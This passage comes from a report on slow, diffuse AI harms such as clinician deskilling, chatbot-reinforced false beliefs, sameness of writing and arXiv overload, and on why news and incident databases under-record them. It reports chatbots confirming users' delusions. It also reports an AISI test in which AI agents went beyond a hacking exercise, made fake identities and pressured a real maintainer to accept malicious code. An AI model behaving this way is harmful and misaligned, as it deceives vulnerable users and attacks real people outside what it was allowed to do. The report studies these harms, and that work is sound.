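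*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) in the three months before the software arrived. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 unassisted procedures (22.4%). If the patients in both periods were alike, the doctors missed adenomas in about six more of every 100 people after the software arrived. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

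The centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest drops. This surprised the researchers, who had assumed that experienced doctors would be less affected. The pattern could be due to chance, because a centre that happened to have three very good months would tend to fall back afterwards.

Despite the random assignment, the study compared two periods rather than two randomly chosen groups, so the season, the mix of patients or a trend already under way could explain some of the drop. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The doctors may also have been busier in the second period. If the centres sent about half of their patients to each group, and the study counted all their procedures, they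 did roughly 1,300 colonoscopies in that period, compared with 795 in the first.

A later trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 procedures. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across:

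| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After the researchers took it away, neither group's performance differed significantly from its baseline. But the trial had few doctors, and three of the less experienced ones did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

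Other specialists are also divided. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* described a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring signal, while *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, calls the research on loss of skill inconsistent. A hospital deciding today would have good evidence that AI can help beginners but only weak evidence that it harms experienced doctors.

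There is even less evidence about reasoning than about spotting shapes on a screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for direct evidence that clinicians lose skills after working with AI and found only the Polish study. In software, He and colleagues cite research suggesting that the ability to evaluate and debug AI output remains concentrated among experienced developers, and that access to AI widens their lead over beginners. Companies will need some of these beginners to become reviewers, but beginners now have good reason to let AI do the work they would have learned from.

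No single patient's record would show the drop, which appears only when someone compares hundreds of procedures from before doctors had AI with hundreds from after. The obvious incident would be a cancer that a doctor overlooked, but doctors overlooked some adenomas before they had AI too, and nobody can say which of the ones they missed in the second period they would otherwise have found.

### Distorted beliefs in individual conversations

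People also use AI systems to find out what is true, and the answers can mislead them. *Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, is the largest study of this so far. It covers 1.5 million conversations that ordinary users had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

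The researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that aren't authentically their own, or acts against their own values. A conversation rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measure disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation could disempower someone in these ways.

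To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A smaller Claude model discarded those that were clearly irrelevant, and a larger one rated the rest on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. For beliefs about reality, a mild case might be a chatbot that lets a wrong statistic pass. In a moderate case it backs up a questionable belief. These are the severe cases:

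| Potential | Severe case | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.076% |
| Value judgment distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.076% |
| Action distortion | The user leaves many decisions and actions, in different parts of life, to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.076% |

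In some of the severe cases, Claude told users they were right to suspect that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them. In others, it agreed with users who said they were prophets or gods. The false belief usually came from the user rather than Claude. The user asked Claude to agree, Claude did so emphatically, and the user built further on the answer.

Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on society and culture, and about 5% of those on health and wellness. They made up less than 1% of conversations on software development, the topic of about 40% of all conversations.

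The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, a user appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, a user had acted against their own values, such as by sending a message Claude had written and regretting it straight away. The researchers found no such signs for value judgments. They consider these figures a lower bound, since people who later realise they were misled rarely return to tell the chatbot.

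All these rates are low, but a low rate can still affect many people. The researchers give the example of a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day, where 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations.

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs up than average, and this was true of all three kinds of distortion. The share was still above average when a user had actually adopted a false belief, which they would have no reason to complain about. It was well below average when a user had acted against their values or judgment, probably because the signs of this often included regret.

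This matters for training because developers use people's preferences to teach models which answers to give. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score possible answers during training, on 360 invented conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies from a chatbot. Choosing the answers the preference model scored highest did not make such replies much more or less common.

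The problem may be growing. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The share also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in topics can't explain all of the increase. The cause is unknown, but newer models may have behaved differently, or users may have become more willing to confide in them.

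The exact rates are uncertain. Over 95% of the AI model's ratings on a test set fell within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a one-level error could rate a moderate case as severe. Severe cases are so rare that misrating a few in every ten thousand harmless conversations could produce much of the total. The study covers one company's chatbot and examines each conversation in isolation. It doesn't compare Claude with friends, horoscopes or websites, where people might have found the same things, or count how often Claude talked someone out of a false belief. Some people also report that AI has given them more control over their lives.

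Some cases already look like incidents. *Who's in Charge?* cites reports linking long conversations with AI to delusions and real-world harm. These cases involve people in severe distress, so readers are likely to see them as mental health emergencies. Most of the conversations that worried the researchers were milder, such as one where a chatbot confidently tells someone what an absent partner is thinking. A person who believes the chatbot may end the relationship and remain satisfied with the advice.

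### Growing sameness of ideas and text

False beliefs do less damage to shared knowledge when people are wrong in different directions. Suppose *n* people estimate some quantity, each with an error of typical size σ. If ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, the typical error of their average is

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

If 100 people estimate a quantity, each with a typical error of 10, and their errors are uncorrelated, the average of their estimates is off by about 1. If their errors have a correlation of 0.1, the average is off by about 3.3, and adding more people barely helps. People who all consult the same few AI models might each become more accurate while their remaining errors become more alike. Whether the group's average becomes more or less accurate depends on which effect is larger.

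Experiments have found this trade-off in creative writing. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, published in *Science Advances*, some participants could get ideas for a short story from a language model. Readers judged their stories more creative and better written, especially those by less creative writers. But the stories resembled one another more than those that people wrote alone.

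Using a different model may not make people's writing much more varied. In 2025, Liwei Jiang and colleagues gave open-ended requests to dozens of language models and found that models from different developers often produced very similar answers. The study examined the models' output, which people can edit or reject, so what they publish may vary more.

*Who's in Charge?* describes users who repeatedly asked Claude for romantic messages and sent them more or less word for word. When He and colleagues sorted pull requests by title, they happened to find that AI tools wrote titles in a more uniform format than developers did, which made the sorting less reliable for comparisons over time. Uniform titles probably help the people who read them, so some sameness is an improvement. None of this evidence shows that a whole society's ideas have narrowed. To show that, researchers would need to compare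 what people wrote or believed over many years, and separate the effect of AI from that of search engines, social media and fashion.

A teacher who receives five nearly identical essays might treat them as an incident, but one of cheating. The teacher notices the similarity only because the essays arrive on the same day. If the same five students had written to five different newspapers, each editor would have seen one competent letter and missed the similarity.

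### Strain on institutions that filter claims

Societies rely heavily on editors, courts, peer reviewers and moderators to sort true claims from false ones, and all of them have limited time. AI makes it easier to produce a claim that looks credible, but a person may still need as long as before to check whether it is true.

This has happened at arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, usually before a journal has reviewed them. Volunteer moderators check that submissions meet basic standards. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two new submissions a month, with at most three under consideration at a time. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) explained that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, so moderators only had to restrain the few people who went far beyond it, but AI has removed that limit. Boboris called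 the new rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

Submissions took eight years to double, growing about 10% a year from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They then nearly doubled again in two years, growing about 40% a year to reach 40,363 in September 2026. That month's submissions produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five papers.

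Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up much of the moderators' time, as Gault (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media. This could delay good papers by days or weeks. Moderators were also seeing more papers of very narrow scope and more single studies split into several articles.

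The limit followed earlier measures. In late 2025 arXiv stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submitted careless AI-written work. Each rule saves moderators some time but can also shut out honest authors, such as newcomers who don't know anyone in the field.

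Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv now limits how much science enters the record according to how much time its volunteers have. Someone who works with AI tools and automated laboratories may get from a question to a result in days, and even rejected papers count towards the monthly limit. On this view, some of the growth in submissions comes from real discoveries, and the right response is to screen papers faster. Boboris agrees that AI makes parts of research faster and easier. The submission figures alone can't show how much of the growth is worth reading.

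The software company in He and colleagues' study faced much the same problem, but it let the volume grow and replaced most human review with AI. arXiv kept its human moderators and tried to restrict the volume, but submissions have not fallen so far. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported a record 42,152 submissions for October, the first month under the new rule. A limit on each author can't stop growth that comes from more people submitting one or two papers each.

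arXiv's new rule is the nearest thing to an incident, and several outlets covered it. But arXiv adopted it only after submissions had been growing for years. The harm to science is harder to report because it consists of papers that appeared a week late, hours that volunteers spent on work nobody needed, and results that researchers missed among 40,000 others.

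## How news and incident records filter out slow harm

Nobody has counted the harm from late scientific papers or careless code reviews, so researchers can't check how much of it reaches the news. They can check this for natural disasters and causes of death, because governments and aid agencies count deaths whether or not journalists report them.

### Disasters on television

In May 1999, a storm in India killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day, a student shot and wounded six classmates at a high school near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting extensively and ignored the storm, and the US government sent its victims no relief. A storm of similar size had struck India about a year earlier, when there was less competing news. The networks covered that storm, and two days later the US ambassador declared it a disaster, which made its victims eligible for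 American aid.

Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, studied 5,212 natural disasters from 1968 to 2002 to find out whether such cases form a pattern. The networks' evening news covered about one disaster in ten, and the Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance, usually the first US agency to respond, sent relief to about one in five. Coverage depended heavily on the type of disaster:

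| Disaster | Share covered | Deaths needed to match one volcano death in coverage | Share that received US relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 30% | 1 | 27% |
| Earthquake | 33% | 2 | 21% |
| Storm | 14% | 280 | 17% |
| Flood | 9% | 674 | 22% |
| Epidemic | 2% | 1,696 | 12% |
| Drought | 4% | 2,395 | 30% |
| Food shortage | 3% | 38,920 | 13% |

The figure for food shortages is an extrapolation. In the statistical model, the chance of coverage rises by about 14 percentage points each time the death toll grows tenfold. A volcanic eruption's chance is 64 points higher than that of a food shortage with the same toll, so the food shortage would need a toll between 10,000 and 100,000 times higher to have the same chance. The data included only 38 food shortages, and the estimate for them has a standard error of ten points. If the gap were ten points smaller, the ratio would fall to about a fifth,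 which is still more than 7,000 food shortage deaths for each death in an eruption.

The method may also exaggerate the difference. The researchers searched for stories from two days before each disaster to forty days after it, but a drought has no obvious first day, and the networks may have covered some famines much later. Andrew Natsios, who later headed the US government's aid agency, had offered another explanation in 1995, which was that slow disasters provide "fewer spectacular events to report on".

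Severe disasters attract both journalists and aid, so a link between coverage and relief doesn't prove that one causes the other. Eisensee and Strömberg looked at disasters that happened during the Olympic Games, when the networks had less time for other news. These disasters were about as severe as others, but the networks were about five percentage points less likely to cover them, and the government was about six points less likely to send relief. To have the same chance of relief as a disaster at another time, a disaster during the Games had to kill three times as many people. The pattern persisted when the researchers left out four Games that had raised political issues.

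News coverage raised the chance of relief by about 68 percentage points (standard error 25) for disasters that the networks would cover only on a quiet news day. The average effect over all disasters was probably no more than 16 points, because some are certain to receive help and others have almost no chance of it, with or without coverage.

This study measured what a government did, unlike the experiments on judged causes of death. It supports the premise that effort follows attention, at least in borderline cases. But droughts received relief more often than earthquakes did, even though the networks rarely covered droughts. The average drought in the data killed more than 18,000 people, and officials probably learned of it from embassies and aid workers. A government can respond to a slow harm without television coverage if its own staff report it.

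Even the slow disasters in this study had already been recorded as events, because the disaster register included only those that met a threshold, such as ten deaths or a declared state of emergency. The economist Amartya Sen had argued that news coverage helps the victims of famine at the expense of people who are always hungry, because a famine is more dramatic. Everyday hunger would not appear in the register.

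Newer data from outside the United States show a similar pattern. Fetzer and Garg (2025), in *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters*, analysed 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries. Foreign media mentioned a country 7.4% more often in the three days after an earthquake there, 2.9% more after a transport or industrial accident, 2.1% more after a wildfire and 1.3% more after a storm. Fetzer and Garg found no reliable rise after floods, droughts or extreme temperatures.

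A three-day window is far too short to capture coverage of a drought, and so is the week on either side used in a separate check. Floods are a better test because many are sudden, so their low coverage suggests that speed isn't the only thing that matters. Coverage rose substantially once a disaster killed more than about 20 people, and it also depended on social ties between the countries. In the German media, a storm that killed 100 people in Bangladesh would get about as much extra coverage as one that killed 43 in Italy. Together, these factors explained only about 19% of the variation in coverage.

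In the University of Warwick's *Research finds that global media distorts coverage of climate disasters* (2026), Fetzer says underreporting may weaken people's sense of urgency about climate change. The study measured only what the media published, so it can't confirm this.

### Causes of death in the news

The same imbalance appears in coverage of ordinary deaths. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared US deaths from 15 causes in 2023 with the number of articles mentioning each cause in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths but received 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism received more than half of the coverage, although homicide caused less than 1% of the deaths and terrorism killed 16 people. The three outlets differed little, despite their different politics.

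Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so one more day of such deaths isn't news. Our World in Data worries that readers may mistake the news for a picture of how common things are, though it doesn't think coverage should match the death statistics and accepts that a newspaper that tried would soon go out of business. Readers may also miss slow improvements, such as the large fall in cancer death rates since the 1990s. A lack of stories about a gradual change therefore doesn't show whether things are getting better or worse.

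Heart disease is much easier to record than most diffuse AI harms. Each death has a date and a certificate, and a health agency counts the certificates. Nobody makes a comparable record when a citizen loses a little influence over the government or a reviewer skims a page.

### What counts as an AI incident

A few public incident databases are the closest equivalent to a death register for AI, and they rely mainly on news reports. The AI Incident Database, which takes submissions from volunteers and has editors check them, defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system. AIAAIC, which also has human editors, requires a "sudden" event that has become public. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an automated monitor that more broadly covers any "event, circumstance or series of events" that leads to certain kinds of harm.

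The OECD's definition could include slow harm, but the monitor's software makes this difficult. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the monitor collects groups of news articles about the same event and processes them in four-day windows. It may treat articles published further apart as separate events. If a newspaper wrote about worsening decisions at a benefits office in March and again in October, the monitor might record two unrelated incidents.

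When Mengesha and colleagues wrote their paper, the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, events that could plausibly have led to an incident. The AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents. It had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from just 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in articles they happen to read, so the database reflects much of the news media's selection of stories.

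Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, classified 499 incidents from the two human-edited databases. They warn that those databases are unlikely to include harms that build up without a single triggering event. They also chose not to guess at long-term consequences. If an image generator copied an artist's work, they would record the copyright violation but not the possibility that such systems will make artists' work less valuable over the years.

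Some slow harms do enter the databases when they force someone to act. Li and colleagues had to add a category for places overwhelmed by AI-generated material, partly because several magazines had closed their online submission pages. The editors had presumably been reading more and more bad submissions before then, but the closures gave reporters something to write about.

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same unevenness in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a larger study of incidents involving children. They classified 1,331 incidents, most of them from the OECD monitor, and assigned none to their categories for the erosion of trust in public information and declining quality of services. The sexualisation of children, such as through fake nude images, was involved in 316 incidents.

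The researchers gave each incident only one code for harm to individuals and one for harm to society, so a slow harm would have gone uncoded if a more obvious harm took its place. The zeros therefore don't show that the slow harms never happened, or even that no report mentioned them. Some slow harms did appear in the data, where 79 incidents involved addiction or compulsive use. In one case, a 14-year-old became attached to a chatbot over several months and then died by suicide. The researchers coded the harm as loss of life, and recorded the dependence that preceded it only as the type of failure.

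### Six filters between a harm and the record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to appear in a public database. Suppose that an acute harm has a 90% chance of passing each one and a slow harm has a 50% chance. These rates are invented, but they show how small losses add up when 1,000 harms of each kind start out:

| Filter | What has to happen | Acute harms left | Slow harms left |
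|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone can notice the harm | 900 | 500 |
| Attribution | Someone recognises that AI was responsible | 810 | 250 |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | 729 | 125 |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | 656 | 63 |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 590 | 31 |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | 531 | 16 |

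The database would contain 53% of acute harms (0.9⁶) and 1.6% of slow harms (0.5⁶). Even if slow harms were ten times as common as acute ones, it would contain more than three acute harms for every slow one.

Improving a single filter doesn't help much. If the database's editors rewrote their definition so that 90% of slow harms passed the last filter, the share on record would rise only from 1.6% to 2.8%. But a definition that excluded slow harms would reduce the share to zero, however many the other filters let through.

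The calculation also assumes that people can count slow harms, but often they can't. A car crash is one harm, but it isn't clear whether ten years of declining trust in a court is one harm, ten or a million.

Mengesha and colleagues compared the databases with an independent estimate for one kind of harm, in which a person in the United States seeks support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages them or fails to discourage them. After removing duplicates and general articles, they found one individual case in the OECD monitor for 2024 and three for 2025. Using OpenAI's figures on its users and its models' responses, they estimated that there were about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

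The two counts measure different things, since journalists mostly report a case when someone dies, is injured or sues, and most of the conversations presumably didn't lead to physical harm. The estimate also assumes that OpenAI's figures apply to other companies' chatbots. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, there would still be tens of thousands of bad conversations a year, compared with a handful of recorded cases.

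The trend in the databases was also misleading. Recorded cases rose, but so did the number of people who turned to chatbots for this kind of support. By the same estimate, the number of these conversations grew from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from about 60% to about a third. Total harm grew because there were so many more conversations, even though chatbots were becoming safer in each one.

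### An attack and a slow decline

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, produced a clear example of an acute incident in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise in which AI agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

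In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

The case passed all six filters within days. The agent had sent data through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, which set off a security alert on the morning of 28 July. Attribution was easy because AISI knew it was running AI agents. It had transcripts of every run, and the proposed change was public. AISI informed the platform that hosted the project and published its findings. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) appeared on 4 August, and the AI Incident Database lists the case as Incident 1633, with four reports. AISI found no resulting real-world harm,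 but the database also accepts near misses.

Even this case could have gone undetected. The unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert, and AISI had no system designed to watch the agents while they worked. It has since started checking past tests for similar behaviour that nobody noticed.

Suppose the reviewers at a payroll software company catch eight out of ten serious faults in proposed code. As AI tools produce more code and most of it works, the reviewers read less carefully, and after three years they catch only four out of ten.

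A missed fault may do nothing for months, so nothing alerts the company. If a manager does notice more faults, the cause could be AI, staff turnover or a more complicated product. The company's system records every approval but not how carefully the reviewer read the code. Managers have little reason to publish bad news about their own reviewers, and customers can't see the problem.

If researchers measured the decline at the company, someone could still submit their paper to the AI Incident Database, which accepts academic articles, although most submissions are news stories. The editors would then have to decide which event the paper described and when it happened.

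The decline might eventually appear in the records through its consequences. If an attacker got malicious code past the tired reviewers, journalists would report it and the databases would list an attack. A rise in such attacks could be a late sign of worse reviews, but it could equally mean that there were more attackers or that they had better tools.

The two cases are more closely related than they appear in the records. The agent in AISI's test failed partly because a person read its code carefully. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. A gradual loss of that vigilance would make the same attack more likely to work, but the database entry for the attack would contain little about that loss.

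### What companies have to report

Laws could make up for some of this by requiring companies to report harms that journalists miss. Mengesha and colleagues summarise the three main laws that require reports of AI incidents, and all of them focus on serious events:

| Law | Who has to report | What they have to report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Serious incidents |
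| California's SB 53 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A similar group of developers | Similar events |

The European law covers far more organisations, but Mengesha and colleagues consider its definition of a serious incident too narrow, because it excludes many harms that an ordinary reader would call serious. The reports also go to different authorities, and nobody is required to combine or publish them. The two American laws don't require public disclosure either. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required reports of AI incidents specifically, so no British law of this kind applied to AISI when it published its findings.

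These rules probably wouldn't require the payroll company to report its reviewers' decline, because the company doesn't develop advanced models and the decline isn't itself a catastrophe or a security breach. If a breach followed, other laws might require the company to report it.

Limiting these laws to events makes them easier to follow and enforce. A company can't meet a reporting deadline unless it knows when the reporting period began, and a regulator can't easily punish it for failing to report something that has no date. A duty to report every gradual decline would be hard to obey and might give regulators more paperwork than they could handle.

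The EU AI Act also has a requirement that could be better suited to detecting slow harm. Providers of high-risk systems must keep collecting and analysing data after a system goes into use, which could help them spot gradual changes. The accompanying code of practice has a similar provision for providers of the riskiest general-purpose models. But neither text specifies how to analyse the data, so two companies with identical systems could reach different conclusions about whether anything had changed.

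### Paying for emergencies instead of prevention

Slow disasters leave more time for prevention than sudden ones, as Our World in Data's *Not all deaths are equal* (2017) notes, but their slowness also keeps them out of the news. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Subramanyam Sahoo argues that AI could turn this imbalance into a lasting loss of human control. In the paper's scenario, AI systems direct officials' attention to whatever provokes the strongest reaction, so governments spend their money on visible crises and move analysts from long-term planning to emergency work. With fewer people able to question what the AI systems recommend, governments hand over more decisions, and the remaining staff get even less practice.

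Eisensee and Strömberg found that news coverage influenced which disasters received relief, which supports the first part of this argument. They didn't examine whether spending on emergencies reduced spending on prevention, and the officials in their study had no AI systems to rely on.

Sahoo expresses the argument as an equation. If C is the ability of people in an institution to challenge and change AI recommendations, then its value a year later is

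C(t+1) = C(t) × (1 − δD(t) − α),

where D is the share of decisions that people leave to AI, δ is the rate at which delegation erodes their ability, and α is the extra loss in a year when they don't use it. In the middle scenario, δ is 0.08 and α is 0.09. If an institution delegated half of its decisions and let its own skills lie idle, it would lose 4% and then 9%, or 13% a year. Half of its ability would be gone in about five years. In the full model, D also rises as C falls, which speeds up the loss.

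Below a certain level of C, Sahoo argues, rebuilding would cost too much to compete with simply using AI. The time needed to reach that point depends heavily on the rates:

| Scenario | δ | α | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.03 | 0.02 | 40–50 years |
| Middle | 0.08 | 0.09 | 15–20 years |
| Fast | 0.15 | 0.15 | 8–12 years |

These timelines come from assumed parameters, not measurements of governments that use AI. Sahoo chose the rates after reading research on subjects such as outsourcing, privatisation and skills that people stop practising, and acknowledges that the rates are very uncertain.

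A point of no return appears in all three of Sahoo's scenarios, which Sahoo treats as a sign that the conclusion is robust. But the equation has no term that allows C to grow, so any institution that keeps delegating must eventually fall below any threshold, whatever the rates. A real government could hire analysts, train its staff or take decisions back from AI. The model doesn't include these responses, so it can't show that they would fail.

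The paper's historical test doesn't settle the matter either. Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention, adjusted for inflation, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered from the financial crisis. The paper says these sums were about 86% and 52% of all federal spending. Those percentages can't be right, because the federal government spent more than $2 trillion in 2007, and $150 billion is less than a tenth of that. The dollar figures might still reflect a real decline, but they depend on which programmes Sahoo counted as prevention, and a budget can shrink for many reasons besides a lack of public attention.

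## How much attention each kind of AI risk receives

A slow harm that never enters an incident database can still get attention. Journalists report predictions as well as events, experts worry about things that haven't happened yet, and companies tell investors what might go wrong. Researchers have counted which AI risks each group mentions or worries about, so the claim of neglect can be tested separately for each group.

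Most of the counts rely on the AI Risk Repository from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which merged dozens of published lists into 24 risks in seven categories. The categories are organised by subject, so diffuse risks appear in several of them. The closest match to gradual disempowerment is "loss of human agency and autonomy", which MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines as people delegating key decisions to AI, or AI making decisions that diminish human control. The repository groups this risk with overreliance on AI under "human-computer interaction". It puts unemployment and the concentration of power under "socioeconomic and environmental harm", and "loss of consensus reality", in which personalised falsehoods leave people without shared facts, under "misinformation".

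### News coverage

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected English-language articles that appeared between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to find articles that described negative effects of AI and to assign each effect to one of the seven categories. This produced 12,385 articles and 36,793 effects. An article could count towards several categories, and the shares varied by country:

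| Category | Some of the risks in it | Share of a country's articles |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Unemployment, concentration of power, energy use | 25–45% |
| Misuse | Cyberattacks, weapons, fraud, propaganda | 31–39% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | Biased decisions, hate speech | 16–26% |
| Misinformation | False answers, loss of shared facts | 15–22% |
| AI safety and failures | AI that pursues the wrong goals, unreliable systems | Up to 21% |
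| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance, loss of human agency | Up to 11% |

Human-computer interaction came last, with 9.3% of all articles and an average of 8.3% per country. Privacy, which is not in the table, came second to last. If loss of human agency is the main diffuse risk, the press neglected it compared with misuse.

But socioeconomic harm, the category with the highest share in any country, also includes diffuse risks that build up slowly, such as unemployment and the concentration of power. The researchers didn't break the categories down into the 24 separate risks, so their figures don't show how many of these articles dealt with the concentration of power and how many with data centres' electricity use.

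The figures also favor sudden risks less than the neglect argument implies. AI takeover falls under the category "AI safety and failures", which also includes chatbot mistakes and never exceeded 21% of a country's articles. Misuse got far more coverage, but much of it wasn't about catastrophes. In the United States, right-leaning outlets mentioned misuse in 43% of their articles, and their examples included the government using AI to push a left-wing agenda. Left-leaning outlets wrote about AI spreading extremist content and conspiracy theories. Very few of their articles dealt with AI advising terrorists on biological weapons. Some of the misuse coverage was therefore about propaganda, which can also contribute to epistemic degradation.

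The last place of human-computer interaction is less certain than the other results, because GPT-4o was worst at recognising that category. The researchers labelled 300 of the effects by hand and compared the model's labels with their own. They used a measure called F1, which combines precision *p*, the share of the model's labels that are correct, with recall *r*, the share of a category's cases that the model finds:

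F1 = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*).

The model's average score across the categories was 0.90, where 1 is perfect, but it scored only 0.76 on human-computer interaction. The ranking would be most misleading if the model never applied this label wrongly but missed many cases. A score of 0.76 would then mean that it found about 61% of the relevant articles, so their true share would be roughly 9.3% / 0.61, or 15%. That would bring the category close to misinformation, though still to less than half the share for misuse. The score itself is uncertain because the hand-labelled sample probably contained few effects of this kind.

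The model also had to assign each effect to a single category. If an article described an office where AI had taken over both the clerks' decisions and their jobs, the model might have recorded only the unemployment.

The choice of articles could also have affected the findings. Allaham and colleagues found links to 178,172 articles from suitable outlets but could retrieve only 31,252, because the rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls or sign-up pages. Newspapers that charge their readers may publish more long features on slow change, which the sample would then underrepresent. The researchers also took nine of their 40 search terms from articles in the AI Incident Database. If this had any effect, it would tilt the sample towards incidents.

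The coverage of human-computer interaction was mostly about people's private or working lives. Left-leaning American outlets described doctors who accepted an AI system's output without enough scrutiny, while right-leaning ones worried that AI would make people lonelier. Both are real, diffuse harms, but neither involves citizens losing influence over the state.

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), the same researchers, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, analysed a larger sample of 16,312 articles from 27 countries and developed their own risk categories instead of using MIT's. Societal risks got the most coverage, followed by legal risks, risks from harmful content and cognitive risks. Existential risks came fifth and environmental risks last. The results don't independently confirm the smaller study, because both samples cover the same period and come from the same news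 database, but they do suggest that stories about human extinction did not dominate the press.

Both counts end in October 2024, before Kulveit and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment*. Journalists have since covered the subject more directly. The CBS News feature of October 2026 described the scenario in its headline as one readers had never heard of, which suggests its editors thought it was new to most people. The following month, Axios reported that AI company leaders were arguing publicly over whether people should hand decisions to AI.

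The quarrel gave reporters named people who had said something on a particular day, which gradual disempowerment itself had not. A diffuse risk can evidently reach the news this way without causing an incident. But an article about a quarrel follows what prominent people say about handing over decisions. It can leave out how many decisions banks or ministries have already handed over, and reporters may lose interest when the argument ends.

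### Expert judgement

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries how much harm each of the 24 risks might do by 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times. Between rounds, participants saw each other's anonymous ratings and reasons and could revise their own. The study ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three rounds.

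Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts did this once for a future in which governments and companies take no new measures against AI risks, and once for a future in which they take "pragmatic", cost-effective ones. These are some of the average probabilities of catastrophe:

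| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or hacking | 21.5% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
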